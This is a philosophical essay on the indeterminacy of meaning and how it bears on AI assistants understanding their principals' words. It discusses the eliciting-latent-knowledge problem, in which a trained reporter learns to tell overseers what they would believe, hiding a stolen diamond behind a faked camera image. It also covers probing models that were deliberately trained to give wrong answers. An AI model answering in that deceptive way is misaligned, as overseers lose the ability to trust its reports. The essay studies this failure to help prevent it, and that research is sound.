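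These rivals matter to an assistant in a way that permuted schemes don't, because a machine that accepted the reversed reading would predict everything the woman did but open the hutch when it tried to help her. Whatever the machine does, its observations leave open some reward function on which its loss is at least half the largest possible loss. Asking her doesn't help in principle either. If her policy includes what she says, then "I want them in" is one more action that the reversed reading explains. An explicit order limits the damage, because what counts as carrying it out doesn't depend on what she wants. But to decide what to do with an ill rabbit, an assistant needs some idea of what she wants.

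If a machine knows only how a person behaves, learning how her brain works might exclude some readings of her behaviour. If she evidently compares her options before choosing, she isn't following a routine regardless of reward. The reversed reading, on which she chooses what she wants least, is harder to exclude this way. A mechanism that scores each option and picks the highest could be picking what she wants most or what she wants least, so someone would have to explain what makes the score a measure of desire rather than aversion.

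Researchers made progress despite the theorem by building the assumptions into their methods. Armstrong and Mindermann mention a promising attempt that starts with a nearly rational planner and adjusts it to fit a person's systematic mistakes. Developers of language models commonly ask people which of two answers is better, and assume that they usually choose the one they prefer, apart from random errors. That assumption excludes the anti-rational reading, but it still leads to wrong conclusions when people make the same mistake repeatedly.

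### The translator and the simulator

In 2021, Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu of the non-profit Alignment Research Center described a problem they called eliciting latent knowledge. Their example is an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault and predicts what the vault's camera will show. A thief could take the diamond and put a convincing picture in front of the camera. The system might correctly predict that the video will look normal, even though it has also worked out that the diamond will be gone.

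To find out what information the system has, its developers train a reporter, an extra component that reads the system's internal state and answers questions such as "Is the diamond in the vault?" People mark the answers, and two different kinds of reporter could get full marks. One translates that information into English. The other works out what a person watching the video would believe and gives that as its answer.

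| What happens | What the camera shows | Translator's answer | Simulator's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody enters the vault | The diamond | Yes | Yes |
| A thief takes the diamond in plain view | An empty stand | No | No |
| A thief leaves a convincing picture | The diamond | No | Yes |

Training on more cases of the third kind could make things worse, because people who don't notice the picture will mark the simulator's answer as correct.

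The simulator uses a bent reading of "The diamond is in the vault", on which the sentence is true whenever someone watching would believe it. Most bent readings, like quus, seem contrived, but a machine might well learn this one, because predicting what people believe is a good way to get high marks from them. This reading may also be easier to learn than the translator's. If the system models the world in terms very unlike ours, translating its knowledge about the diamond could take a longer program than simulating a person. The three researchers considered ways to favour the translator, such as penalising reporters that were complicated or did too much computation. For each method, they could describe a plausible system for which training would still produce the simulator.

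There is a fact about where the diamond is, and presumably about which reporter training produced. The problem is therefore underdetermination, but more evidence of the same kind can't fix it.

The Alignment Research Center later worked on formal explanations of how models produce their outputs, partly hoping to detect normal-looking answers with abnormal causes. In 2022, Collin Burns and colleagues looked inside language models for a quantity that behaves like truth, taking opposite values for a statement and its negation. They could do this without telling the model which statements were true. In 2023, Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues showed that many other quantities pass the same test. When the text mentioned what a character called Alice thought, for example, the method could pick out Alice's opinion instead of the truth. Alex Mallen and colleagues had more encouraging results with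 models trained to make mistakes whenever the name "Bob" appeared. They could often read the correct answer from the middle layers even when the model gave the wrong one. But unlike the people watching the vault, these researchers already knew the correct answers.

### When two learners must share a concept

Perhaps learners that understand the same world tend to learn the same concepts, which would make the translator easier to find. Wentworth and Lorell (2025) asked in *Natural Latents* when this has to happen. They start with a problem they associate with Quine, that two models can make the same predictions but have very different contents.

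Two agents, Alice and Bob, observe two parts of the world, X₁ and X₂, and agree about how probable every observation is. Each explains the observations with a latent variable, something they don't observe directly, and their two variables may be quite different.

Suppose a new rabbit is equally likely to be white or brown, and a camera photographs it once in the morning and once in the evening. Each photo shows the rabbit's colour and whether it is sitting or lying down, and its morning pose is unrelated to its evening pose. Alice's variable, the colour, meets two conditions.

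- Mediation: once Alice knows the colour, the morning photo gives her no further information about the evening photo.
- Redundancy: she can tell the colour from either photo alone.

A variable that meets both conditions is a natural latent. Bob's variable records the colour and the morning pose. It satisfies mediation but not redundancy, because the evening photo doesn't show how the rabbit was sitting in the morning. Anyone who knows the value of Bob's variable can still work out Alice's by ignoring the pose.

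Wentworth and Lorell prove that whenever Alice's variable is a natural latent and Bob's satisfies mediation, the value of Bob's variable determines the value of Alice's. The idea is that both photos carry the information about colour, and any variable that fully explains how the photos are related must contain whatever information they share.

They also show that Alice has no other way to guarantee a translation. Bob can use the whole morning photo as his variable, since someone who already knows everything in that photo can't learn more about it from the evening one. So Alice must be able to read her variable off the morning photo. Bob could also have used the evening photo, so she must be able to read it off that one too, which is the redundancy condition. If Alice and Bob both use natural latents, each can translate the other's.

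The result still holds approximately when there are small errors, which Wentworth and Lorell measure in bits. One bit is the uncertainty about a fair coin toss. If Bob's variable misses perfect mediation by *m* bits, and either observation alone leaves at most *r* bits of uncertainty about Alice's variable, then knowing Bob's variable leaves at most *m* + 2*r* bits of uncertainty about Alice's.

The worked example is a coin whose bias could be anything from 0 to 1, with every value equally likely. Carol flips it 1,000 times and notes which side came up more often, then does the same with another 1,000 flips. The bias satisfies mediation exactly, so *m* is 0. The two batches almost always have the same majority, and knowing the second batch leaves an average of only 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the first batch's majority. The theorem therefore guarantees that knowing the coin's bias leaves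 at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about the majority. Most of the uncertainty comes from coins that are nearly fair.

Natural latents don't always exist. An exact one exists only if something can be determined from either of the two observations alone, and the observations are independent given its value. Temperature comes close in a gas at equilibrium, because any reasonably large portion of the gas gives nearly the same temperature, and the detailed states of distant portions are nearly independent given that temperature. It is much less obvious that "family photo" or "old file" names a natural latent.

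### What does the selecting?

For Lewis, a property is natural because of real similarities among things, whatever anyone knows about them. Wentworth and Lorell rely instead on a statistical relation between two parts of the world, as the agents predict it. This gives them an advantage over Lewis, because they don't need to measure the length of a definition and so don't have to choose a language to write it in. Renaming the values of a variable one for one doesn't change mediation or redundancy.

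But because of the same feature, natural latents can't be used to choose between permuted schemes. If Bob writes "white" where Alice writes "brown" and vice versa, they can still translate each other's variables perfectly. The theorem is about whether a translation exists, and two translations that carry the same information are equally good.

Whether a bent reading can be ruled out depends on what the observations show. Suppose someone proposes a variable that gives the rabbit's colour if it was lying down in the morning, and is blank otherwise. The evening photo doesn't reveal the variable's value, so it isn't a natural latent. But if both photos also show the date, which isn't fixed in advance, the natural latent is the colour together with the date. Someone who thought in terms of grue and bleen could instead use grueness together with the date, which carries exactly the same information.

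The agents must also agree on how to divide what they observe into X₁ and X₂. With two photographs, or two portions of gas, the division seems obvious. But someone who divided the world in a stranger way might find different natural latents. A sceptic could therefore ask what makes the familiar division the right one, which is something like Lewis's question again. Wentworth and Lorell say that even when the agents agree on the parts, they still have to work out which words refer to which natural latents.

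Work on natural latents suggests that many kinds of learner will tend to use them, because they are compact summaries of what one part of the world implies about another. This is offered as an intuitive expectation, not a theorem. Whether AI systems do converge on shared concepts is an empirical question.

### Are neural networks converging?

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) argues that different neural networks are coming to represent inputs in similar ways. A network turns each input into a long list of numbers, its representation of that input, and the distance between two such lists can be measured. Huh and colleagues reported that as vision models and language models get larger, they become more alike in which inputs they represent as close together and which as far apart. They hypothesize that networks are approaching a shared statistical model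 of reality.

One of their tests compares which items a vision model and a language model place close together. For example, the vision model might be given 1,001 pictures and the language model their captions. For each picture, the test finds the ten other pictures that the vision model places nearest to it, and the ten other captions that the language model places nearest to its caption. If the models were unrelated, about 1 per cent of these neighbours would match by chance. A larger overlap suggests that the models represent the same things as similar.

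Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found two reasons why large models can look more alike than they are. Some similarity measures give higher scores by chance when the lists of numbers being compared are longer. Researchers also tend to compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match, which gives deeper models more chances of a high score. To correct for both, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the inputs so that the pairs no longer matched, and counted only similarity above the level the shuffled pairs produced. The growth in overall similarity then largely disappeared. Agreement about neighbours remained, but agreement about the exact distances to those neighbours did not.

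Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, reply that the correction itself can remove the trend. In one family of language models, it changed the trend with model size from 0.68 to −0.85, and they could predict this negative trend from properties of single models. When they compared fixed layers rather than the best-matching ones, the trend kept its direction after the correction. They regard overall convergence as an open question.

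Shi and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about two other tests. *Back into Plato's Cave* (2026) used more inputs, and the overlap between neighbours collapsed. But in a larger collection the ten nearest neighbours are closer to each input, which makes the test stricter. When the number of neighbours grew with the collection, the overlap stayed nearly stable for some models. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) looked for larger-scale agreement by linking all the inputs into a tree with the shortest possible total length. Shi and colleagues found that about 88 per cent of the links their models shared joined an input to its nearest neighbour, so this test mostly repeats the neighbour test.

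Researchers also disagree about the cause of the similarity. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) found that randomly initialised language models were more similar to one another than trained ones, which suggests that much of the similarity comes from the models' shared design. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence overwhelming, but finds no consensus on what the models are converging to. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) accepts that models share a structure of meanings, but rejects the Platonic explanation as unmotivated.

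Even perfect convergence between two systems' internal states would not determine what those states represent. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (Landau and Keren, 2026) illustrates this with a problem that the philosopher Jerry Fodor raised for theories of the mind. Suppose a certain state in an animal's brain usually occurs when it sees a dog, but sometimes when it sees a horse in bad light. As with "rabbit or distant hare", correlation alone doesn't decide whether the state represents dogs and is sometimes mistaken, or represents something broader and is always right. If two animals had exactly similar states, the same question would arise about both.

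Two networks trained on the wolf classifier's pictures could agree perfectly about which pictures are alike because both had learned to detect snow. If models converge because they learn from the same human text and photographs, their concepts may be more like ours, which is useful to a principal. But many models could then share the same mistake, so a second model's agreement is weak evidence that the first has learned the right concept.

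Landau and Keren look for an answer in a state's function. On Nicholas Shea's theory, a state can acquire content when learning stabilises it because it helps the system succeed. This explains how a trained machine could represent things without having evolved, but it doesn't obviously help us tell the two reporters apart. Training rewards the simulator as often as the translator. So if success in training fixes what an answer means, we still have to say whether the system succeeded at telling the truth or at agreeing with the people marking the answers.

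### Looking inside the system

Researchers know far more about the inside of an AI system than Lewis's investigator could realistically have known about Karl. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, Chalmers proposes using this knowledge to build a "thought log", a running record of a system's beliefs and goals. A list of active concepts wouldn't be enough, because the concepts *kill* and *humans* could be active in a system whose goal is to avoid killing humans.

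Theories of content usually draw on two principles. According to the information principle, a state represents what it correlates with under the right conditions. According to the use principle, it represents what it leads the system to act on. Chalmers thinks that neither principle is enough alone, and that use often leaves what a state represents indeterminate.

One method is to train a probe, a small classifier that predicts a fact from a network's internal activity. Researchers have trained a network on the board game Othello and used probes to read the position of the pieces from its activity. When they altered the activity to correspond to a different position, the network made moves that suited the new position. So the activity carried information about the board, and the network used it to choose its moves.

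To train a probe, though, researchers have to know which statements are true. They know where the pieces are in Othello, but with the vault they could train a probe only on the cases they understood. The probe might then learn to detect what people believe, just as the reporter might.

Other methods have their own weaknesses. Researchers have edited a network so that it places the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The edited network's travel advice for seeing the tower is to fly to Rome, but when asked which tower Rome has, it doesn't output "the Eiffel Tower". A component that seems to stand for the Golden Gate Bridge can also respond to other bridges. A model's written reasoning may not be what produced its answer.

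Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, asked whether the inside of a network supports only one explanation. They trained networks small enough to check every candidate explanation. One network computed "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. Many different parts of this network could each do the full computation perfectly, and each part had several acceptable interpretations. They also looked for two different algorithms inside the network. For each algorithm, they changed an intermediate step, made the matching change in the network, and checked whether the outputs still agreed. The outputs always agreed for both algorithms.

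Some of these results are more troubling than others. Two parts of a network may each be able to do the same job because one is a backup, and then we don't have to choose between hypotheses. Two algorithms that both match the network perfectly are closer to Quine's two translation manuals, because each is supposed to be what the network computes, and both fit the evidence even when it includes the network's internal workings. A stricter test might still exclude one of them. Méloux and colleagues discuss such tests, and also the option of requiring only that an explanation help people predict or control the network.

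Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, looked for similar effects in small language models trained on ordinary text. Answering one question meant going from *The Lion King* to its main character, Simba, and from Simba to the answer, Scar. When Yavuz set 12 selected neurons to the values they had when the model was asked only for the main character, the model answered "Simba" instead. Doing the same to 12 random neurons never changed the answer.

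Yavuz tested all 4,096 possible subsets of twelve neurons. On this question, four neurons were enough to change the answer in one model. Across other questions of the same kind, two groups with no neurons in common could each change the answer for 3 of 10 questions in one model, 7 of 10 in another and 7 of 8 in a third.

An earlier experiment in the same paper shows the risk of relying on use alone. Switching off 12 neurons reduced a model's preference for the correct capital of a country by 27 per cent, while switching off random neurons again had almost no effect. But the 12 neurons had nearly the same values whichever country the question was about, and swapping their values between questions changed almost nothing. The model used them to answer, but Yavuz found no evidence that they carried information about Paris or any other capital.

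*Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) found that different explanations of the same model behaviour weren't interchangeable in practice. Different but defensible ways of analysing a model gave different circuits, and these circuits didn't do the same thing.

Internal evidence can still help with bent readings, even before a case arises in which the readings differ. If researchers could find the part of the system that tracks the diamond and change it without changing the predicted video, the translator would change its answer but the simulator wouldn't. The hard step is finding that part without already knowing when the system is right. No such experiment would distinguish the ordinary scheme from a permuted one, because a permutation can reassign what every internal state represents as well as what every word refers to.

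### Letting the community settle it

Perhaps a system's words can refer to the right things even if it has learned the wrong concept. Putnam pointed out that many people can't tell an elm from a beech, but when one of them points to an elm and says "That's a beech", the remark is false. Their word "beech" still refers to beeches because they use it as other people do and leave it to experts to say which trees are beeches.

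In *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, Mandelkern and Linzen (2023) imagine a student called Luke who has read only one sentence about the mathematician Peano, which wrongly credits him with Gödel's proof that arithmetic is incomplete. When Luke repeats the claim, he says something false about Peano, not something true about Gödel, because the name he picked up traces back to Peano. They apply the same reasoning to language models, which could inherit the name from their training text without having correct beliefs about Peano.

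To refer to Peano by name, a model must belong to the community that uses the name. Ants that happened to trace "Peano" in the sand wouldn't be referring to anyone. One could object that a model doesn't intend to use words as people do. Mandelkern and Linzen answer that reference can require at most a very undemanding, implicit intention, since small children can refer to things. They leave open whether models have even that kind of intention.

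If a system can defer in this way, its word "wolf" refers to wolves even while it is sorting pictures by snow. In that sense, it is making mistakes about wolves rather than correctly applying its own word for snowy scenes. But referring to wolves doesn't help it sort the pictures correctly. Similarly, someone who can't tell elms from beeches can talk about elms, but should ask someone who can tell them apart before acting on a guess about which tree is which.

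An assistant that defers to a community's usage also inherits any indeterminacy in the community's words. English speakers' past usage of "indoors" may, as a whole, fit a bent reading, just as the household's does. This is less of a drawback for an assistant than it sounds, because its job is to use the word as the principal does. Deferring to her achieves that even if nothing else settles what the word refers to.

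An AI system does have to defer to the right people about what a word means. Mandelkern and Linzen accept that a model may belong to many speech communities at once, which could make what its words refer to more indeterminate than it is for a person. In "Put the football away", "football" means a different kind of ball in London than in Dallas. The relevant community for "family photos" may be a single household.

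A system can also defer to people about the wrong thing. The simulator in the vault example seems to defer to them about whether the diamond is there, because it gives the answer they would give. But people don't use the word "diamond" for whatever they believe to be a diamond. If they found the picture in front of the camera, they would say that the diamond had been gone all along. A system that deferred to them about what the word means would therefore tell them that the diamond was gone, even while they watched the video and believed it was still there.

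## Is indeterminacy a separate problem from the normativity of meaning?

A system that defers to people about what "diamond" means is trying to use the word correctly, and "correctly" seems to describe how one ought to use it. If "correctly" always implies an "ought", then what a principal's words refer to is partly a question about norms. Lewis's theory would then be incomplete, because it describes speakers and properties without mentioning obligations.

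### Kripke's two demands

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) quotes Kripke's two requirements for an answer to his sceptic. The answer must say which fact about the woman made it true that she meant plus and not quus, and it must "show how I am justified in giving the answer '125'".

The request for a fact that gives an expression its meaning is a request for something that determines its extension, and most philosophers accept that any such fact must do so. Whatever makes "green" mean green has to make the word true of green things and not of grue ones, and whatever makes "+" mean plus has to pair 68 and 57 with 125.

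Philosophers disagree about what Kripke's demand for a justification requires. Many take it to be about obligation. If the woman means plus, she ought to answer 125, so a fact without that consequence can't be what her meaning consists in. Others think Kripke wanted a fact that she could give as her reason for answering 125. Crispin Wright asks for an explanation of how people know what they mean without having to observe their own behaviour. All these readings raise a problem for theories that base meaning on dispositions, because the fact that she would say 125 doesn't seem to give her a reason to say it.

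The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy questions whether the two demands can be sharply separated. If a speaker applied "table" to tables, a minute later to chairs, and then to apples, lions and the sky, we couldn't say that she meant anything in particular by it. That seems right, but we can explain it by saying that her use lacks a pattern that could give the word an extension, without saying that she neglected a duty.

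### From "correct" to "ought"

In 1989, Paul Boghossian made the best-known attempt to derive an obligation from a term's extension. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Normativity of Meaning and Content* (2009) calls it the simple argument.

1. If "green" means green, it is correct to apply the word to a thing if and only if the thing is green.
2. So a speaker who means green by "green" ought to apply it to a thing if and only if the thing is green.

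The conclusion is too demanding, because nobody could apply "green" to every green thing. Changing "if and only if" to "only if" makes it too weak, because it then implies that the speaker has no duty to call a brown rabbit "green", but not that she has a duty to refrain. Daniel Whiting avoids both problems by replacing the duty with a permission, so that she *may* apply the word to a thing if and only if it is green.

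Each version still needs a step from "correct" to "ought" or "may". Opponents say that "correct" in the first step only sorts uses of a word into true and false. A key fits some locks and not others, but nobody has a duty to put it in the ones it fits. Normativists reply that calling something correct always implies a norm. Since both sides accept the first step, they sort uses of "green" in the same way. They disagree only about whether a speaker who uses the word incorrectly has done something she shouldn't.

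Wikforss (2001), in *Semantic Normativity*, describes someone who sees a cow, takes it for a horse and says "That's a horse." The statement is false because the speaker is wrong about the animal, but they have used "horse" just as someone who means horse by it would. Similarly, a lie about a horse works only if "horse" keeps its usual meaning.

Whiting can say that the obligation to apply words correctly is weak, and that a good reason for lying outweighs it. The philosopher Anandi Hattiangadi answers that if neither the speaker nor the audience cares about the truth, there isn't even a weak obligation. Whiting thinks there is still a violation, though not a serious one. It is hard to see what would settle this, but neither answer would change what "horse" is true of. Wikforss calls explaining what a word is true of "just the old problem of accounting for reference", and thinks it has nothing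 to do with norms.

### Quine's argument has no "ought" in it

Quine's indeterminacy belongs to that old problem. His argument depends on a limit on the evidence, since he holds, in a passage quoted by Pagin (1995), that nothing justifies comparing the meanings of words except people's "dispositions to respond overtly to socially observable stimulations". In another passage Pagin quotes, from more than thirty years later, Quine agrees with critics that indeterminacy follows from his behaviourism. He says nothing in either passage about how speakers ought to use their words.

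White (2012), in *The Indeterminacy of Translation*, describes a man called Smith who walks through a large city and confidently calls certain strangers "bachelors", although he can't know whether they are married. One interpreter concludes that Smith uses "bachelor" for anyone with a jaunty step, sharp clothes and the air of a bon vivant. Another concludes that Smith means by the word what everyone else does, but believes he is clairvoyant. If we show Smith a marriage certificate, he ignores it, which fits both interpretations. On the first, the certificate is irrelevant to what he said, and on the second, he is sure it must be wrong. White argues that questioning Smith might not settle the matter either.

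An interpreter relying on charity would probably prefer the first interpretation, since it doesn't credit Smith with a belief in clairvoyance. But whether or not the example is a convincing case of indeterminacy, White describes it entirely in terms of what Smith says, believes and would do.

Kripke's argument differs from Quine's in several ways:

| | Quine | Kripke's sceptic |
|---|---|---|
| Which facts count? | What speakers do and would do | Those facts and everything in the speaker's mind |
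| What is a typical rival reading? | "Rabbit" means "undetached rabbit part" | "Plus" means quus |
| Could a new case count against a rival? | No, if the rest of the translation changes to match | Yes, but other rivals would remain |
| Does the argument need an "ought"? | No | Only for the demand for a justification, on the usual reading of it |

Kripke wondered whether the sceptic's argument would also support Quine's conclusion without Quine's behaviourism. He wrote that if no amount of access to a speaker's mind reveals whether she means plus or quus, perhaps the same holds for rabbits and rabbit stages. Liu disagrees in *Kripkenstein*, arguing that a speaker who can look into her own mind should be able to tell rabbits from rabbit stages, because they have been different things all along, whereas plus and quus have given the same answer in every case she has dealt with.

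Kripke seems to have the stronger argument. The sceptic argued that nothing in a mental image settles how to apply it, and an image of a rabbit could equally be an image of a rabbit stage. So we can argue for Quine's conclusion from a much larger body of facts, still without mentioning what anyone ought to say.

### What remains if meaning isn't normative

Philosophers who reject the normativity of meaning don't usually claim to have also solved the problem of indeterminacy. They think they have removed one of the sceptic's arguments, and they disagree about how serious the others are.

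Wikforss thinks the main problem that remains is the problem of error. A theory based on use says that two speakers can't differ in meaning unless they differ somewhere in how they use, or would use, their words. But it needn't say that every difference in use makes a difference in meaning. Two sisters who use "rabbit" alike, except that one of them once applied it to a cat at dusk, can still mean the same thing, as long as the theory treats that use as a mistake. Wikforss sees no reason in principle why such a theory must fail, but she thinks it is a serious question whether anyone could say which differences matter without using notions like belief and meaning.

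Hattiangadi (2007), in *Oughts and Thoughts*, argues that the sceptic can't show that there are no facts about meaning without assuming that meaning is normative, and that this assumption is false. But she also considers every theory of meaning proposed so far and concludes that none of them works, as Ginsborg (2010) explains in a review of the book. Hattiangadi thinks a dispositional theory can deal with very long numbers, because a disposition to add may be made up of simpler ones, such as dispositions to add single digits and to carry. She thinks mistakes are harder to explain, and that they defeat a wide range of theories, including those based on biological function and community usage.

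She still believes there are facts about meaning, because she thinks the sceptic's conclusion refutes itself. Her position is rather like Lewis's in 1974, when he trusted that any constraints still missing from his account of Karl would turn up.

Suppose a theorist says that to mean plus is to be disposed to give the sum, and that other dispositions interfere when the woman is tired. Hattiangadi demands a principled way to distinguish the disposition that fixes the meaning from those that produce mistakes. Ginsborg doubts that Hattiangadi can justify this demand. She thinks Kripke made a similar one because he believed that meanings must guide speakers, which Hattiangadi denies. Without that belief, why can't the theorist just point to the disposition to add, which is clearly the more natural candidate?

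But the demand for a principle doesn't depend on Kripke's belief about guidance. Someone who wants to know only what "plus" is true of can still ask why one disposition fixes this rather than another. Replying that the disposition to add is more natural comes close to Lewis's answer to the sceptic, so it needs a defence of naturalness but not a theory of obligation.

The sceptic can also question whatever principle the theorist offers. Suppose principle P assigns plus to the woman's word based on all her dispositions and classes her odd answers as mistakes, while principle P′ assigns quus based on the same dispositions. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, the dispositions don't determine which principle is right. So rejecting the normativity of meaning leaves this part of the problem unchanged.

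### Does Quine's problem contain a hidden norm?

Kripke would not have accepted that determinacy is the whole problem. He wrote that "the relation of meaning and intention to future action is normative, not descriptive." He meant that if the woman intends to keep using "+" as she did before, she *should* answer 125, whatever she is disposed to say.

Wikforss replies that if I intend to eat an apple and eat a pear instead, I haven't fulfilled my intention, but it doesn't follow that I have failed to do anything I ought to have done. Saying that only an apple would fulfil the intention explains what the intention is. Orders work the same way. If a burglar shouts "Open the safe!" at the household assistant, it is clear what would satisfy the order, but the assistant has no duty to obey it.

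According to Boghossian, Kripke seems to have thought that even a disposition that matched a word's extension exactly could not constitute its meaning, because dispositions are descriptive and meaning isn't. If that is right, the two problems are separate in Kripke's view, since someone could solve the problem of extension and still face the normative one.

*The meaning paradox* (2020), a handout for a philosophy course, argues that the difference between Quine and Kripke's sceptic is superficial, because Quine was also talking about norms. Quine claims that there is no respectable scientific reason to prefer one translation manual to another, and a claim about what we have reason to prefer is normative.

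Translators look for reasons to choose one translation over another, but scientists do the same when they choose between theories. A physicist's need for reasons doesn't make facts about electrons normative. The translator's reasons also apply to the translator, so they don't imply that the speaker ought to say anything. Quine's thesis is stronger than the claim that translators lack reasons to choose, because he holds that there is nothing for them to be right or wrong about.

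A more ambitious version of the suggestion is that "gavagai" refers to rabbits simply because translators have most reason to adopt a manual that says so. Reasons would then be part of what gives the word its meaning, and Quine's problem would depend on them after all.

### Norms that follow from meaning and norms that determine it

This suggestion reverses the order of explanation in the simple argument, where the meaning comes first and an obligation follows from it. The philosophers Kathrin Glüer and Åsa Wikforss distinguish between norms that follow from meaning and norms that determine it. A norm that determines a word's meaning must be in force before the word can have that meaning.

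We can't use norms that follow from meaning to determine which of two meanings a word has. If Smith means "unmarried man" by "bachelor", perhaps he ought to take the word back when he sees a marriage certificate, but if he means "jaunty, sharply dressed person", he needn't. Both conditionals can be true, and we need to know what Smith means before we can tell which one applies to him. With a permuted scheme, we can't even find a difference in the obligations. "Clover is indoors" is true in the same circumstances on both schemes, so a duty to say it only when true requires the same behaviour on both.

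A thesis about norms that follow from meaning can still support scepticism, because Kripke's sceptic uses it as a test that any candidate for the meaning of a word must pass. If no fact passed, nobody would mean anything by any word, and the ordinary reading would be no more correct than the bent one. Hattiangadi thinks the sceptic's general argument depends on this test. So normativity provides one argument for indeterminacy, but a norm of this kind could never resolve the indeterminacy by settling whether a word means plus or quus.

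Norms that determine meaning could, at least in principle, rule out a bent reading. They resemble the rules of a sport. Ice hockey prohibits spearing an opponent with the stick, and without rules like this one the game wouldn't be ice hockey. A rule might likewise make "indoors" mean what it does. If the household's rule is to use the word only for what is inside a building, whatever the temperature, then the bent reading, which differs on nights below −15 °C, is wrong.

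But what puts that rule in force rather than a bent one? *Against Content Normativity* (Glüer and Wikforss 2009) presents a dilemma for the corresponding view about thoughts, that norms give them their content. If following a rule requires having it in mind, then the thought of the rule needs a content too, which requires another rule, and so on without end. If people can follow a rule without having it in mind, it is unclear what the rule adds to the fact that they behave regularly. Quine had similarly warned in 1935 that linguistic rules might become "an idle label". According to *Rules Regresses*, the situation is slightly more complicated than this dilemma suggests.

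Some rules, such as a state's laws, are in force whether or not anyone has them in mind. But this doesn't explain what makes a community's rule for "indoors" the ordinary one rather than the bent one, since everything its members have done so far fits both.

Liu describes a case that shows how little a rule might help with Quine's examples. In it, a community permits only one of two translation manuals. Both manuals fit everything that anyone says or does, so no one could tell from outward signs whether a member was breaking the rule by using the other one. The community could therefore punish members for saying "undetached rabbit part" but not for meaning it.

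Christopher Gauker suggests that sentences like "'Rabbit' means rabbit" are proposals about how to use a word. On his view, people make these proposals to coordinate their use of language, which removes an indeterminacy that nothing else could resolve. This could work well for "old files", if the household agrees to use the phrase for anything nobody has opened in a year. It is less clear how it could work for a whole language, since a proposal has to be in words, and a permuted scheme would reinterpret those words too.

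Ginsborg's view avoids the regress because the norms she describes don't require a speaker to have a rule in mind first. If a pupil has written 2, 4, 6, 8 and so on up to 1000, it seems appropriate to continue with 1002, and Ginsborg thinks we can see this before we attach any meaning to "+2". Likewise, a child who has learned "green" from samples can take herself to be using it appropriately for a new green thing without first thinking that the word means green rather than grue. On this view, a word is meaningful to a speaker partly because she takes her uses of it to be appropriate in this basic way.

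A speaker's sense that her use of a word is appropriate may explain the difference between a child who says "green" and a parrot that makes the same sound. But on the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's account of this view, that sense determines only whether she means something or nothing, while her dispositions to use the word determine which meaning it has. Kripke's sceptic can therefore still ask which meaning her dispositions fix. Norms reduce indeterminacy only if they help choose between candidate meanings, as they do in Williams's theory, which favours interpretations on which people are reasonable.

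### Which reading should an assistant act on?

Even if something settles what every word in an instruction means, the assistant still has to decide what to do with the instruction, and this is clearly a question about what it ought to do. Developers write rules to answer it.

*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes the values and behaviour Anthropic intends for its model Claude. It lists three kinds of principal: Anthropic, the businesses and developers who build on its models, and the people who use them. Anthropic may also give Claude more specific guidelines, such as on medical advice or cybersecurity. It wants Claude to put these guidelines before general helpfulness, but also to recognise that Anthropic's "deeper intention is for Claude to behave safely and ethically". The 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec, a public document with a similar purpose,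 instructed OpenAI's models to consider the intention behind an instruction as well as its wording.

Suppose one of these guidelines prohibited stating the dose of a prescription medicine. A father writes that his daughter is having a severe allergic reaction and that he is holding her prescribed injector but can't read the dose on the label. The meaning of "dose" is clear here, and the guideline plainly covers his question. A model that appeals to the intention behind the guideline is deciding whether to do what its words require, not discovering that "dose" has a different extension.

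A developer's rule of this kind gets its authority from the model's role, much as an employee's duty to follow a reasonable instruction comes from the job. It doesn't have to follow from the meanings of words, so Wikforss and Whiting could agree completely about how Claude should treat the guideline while disagreeing about whether the word "dose" imposes any obligation of its own. The rule also can't settle what words refer to, because a model has to understand "safely" and "ethically" to follow it.

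### Three evenings with the rabbits

On the first evening, the principal gives her usual order, and the assistant knows that it should bring in Clover, Bramble and Thistle. Even if philosophers agreed that meaning a word in a certain way creates no obligations, they could still disagree about whether anything makes "Clover" refer to Clover rather than to whatever a permutation assigns to her. The assistant doesn't need to wait for an answer, because it should bring in the same animals under either reference scheme.

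Suppose that Lewis was right and naturalness has settled what every word refers to. On the second evening, the principal's brother points at a brown hat on the lawn and says "There's another rabbit", just because he feels like it. Everyone can see that it is a hat, and nobody minds. "Rabbit" is definitely not true of the hat, and the assistant is right to leave it where it is. Whiting would say that the brother has broken a very minor obligation that comes with meaning rabbit by "rabbit", while Hattiangadi would say that he has said something false but broken no obligation.

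On the third evening, both of those disputes are over, and the principal calls from an upstairs window, "Bring in the rabbit by the shed!" The animal by the shed is a wild hare, so strictly there is no rabbit there to bring in. She might want the hare indoors because it looks hurt, in which case the assistant should fetch it. Or she might have mistaken it for Thistle, who is already asleep in the kitchen, in which case the assistant should leave the hare alone and tell her where Thistle is. The assistant can't work out which to do just from knowing exactly what "rabbit" refers to, so it should call up and ask.

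## Do the replies to indeterminacy themselves depend on norms?

Quine and Kripke's sceptic can both raise their problem about reference without mentioning what anyone ought to do, but Lewis's reply is harder to state that way. Lewis wrote in 1974 that we should represent Karl, the person being interpreted, as "believing what he ought to believe, and desiring what he ought to desire". If we take this principle of charity literally, facts about what people ought to think help to determine what Karl thinks, and so what his words mean. The principle is important to Lewis's reply because he used it to exclude the interpretation on which a person expects emeralds to be grue.

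### What does "reasonable" mean?

Lewis immediately replaced the "ought" with something easier to check, namely what we would have believed in Karl's place. In our opinion, that is what Karl ought to believe. Lewis answered the complaint that this is only our opinion by asking, "Better we should go by an opinion we don't hold?" His more exact version requires only that Karl roughly share our basic values and our way of getting from evidence to beliefs. The match is only rough because training also affects people's methods and values. For example, Karl may never have learned to beware of hasty generalisation, or he may have learned to like raw eel.

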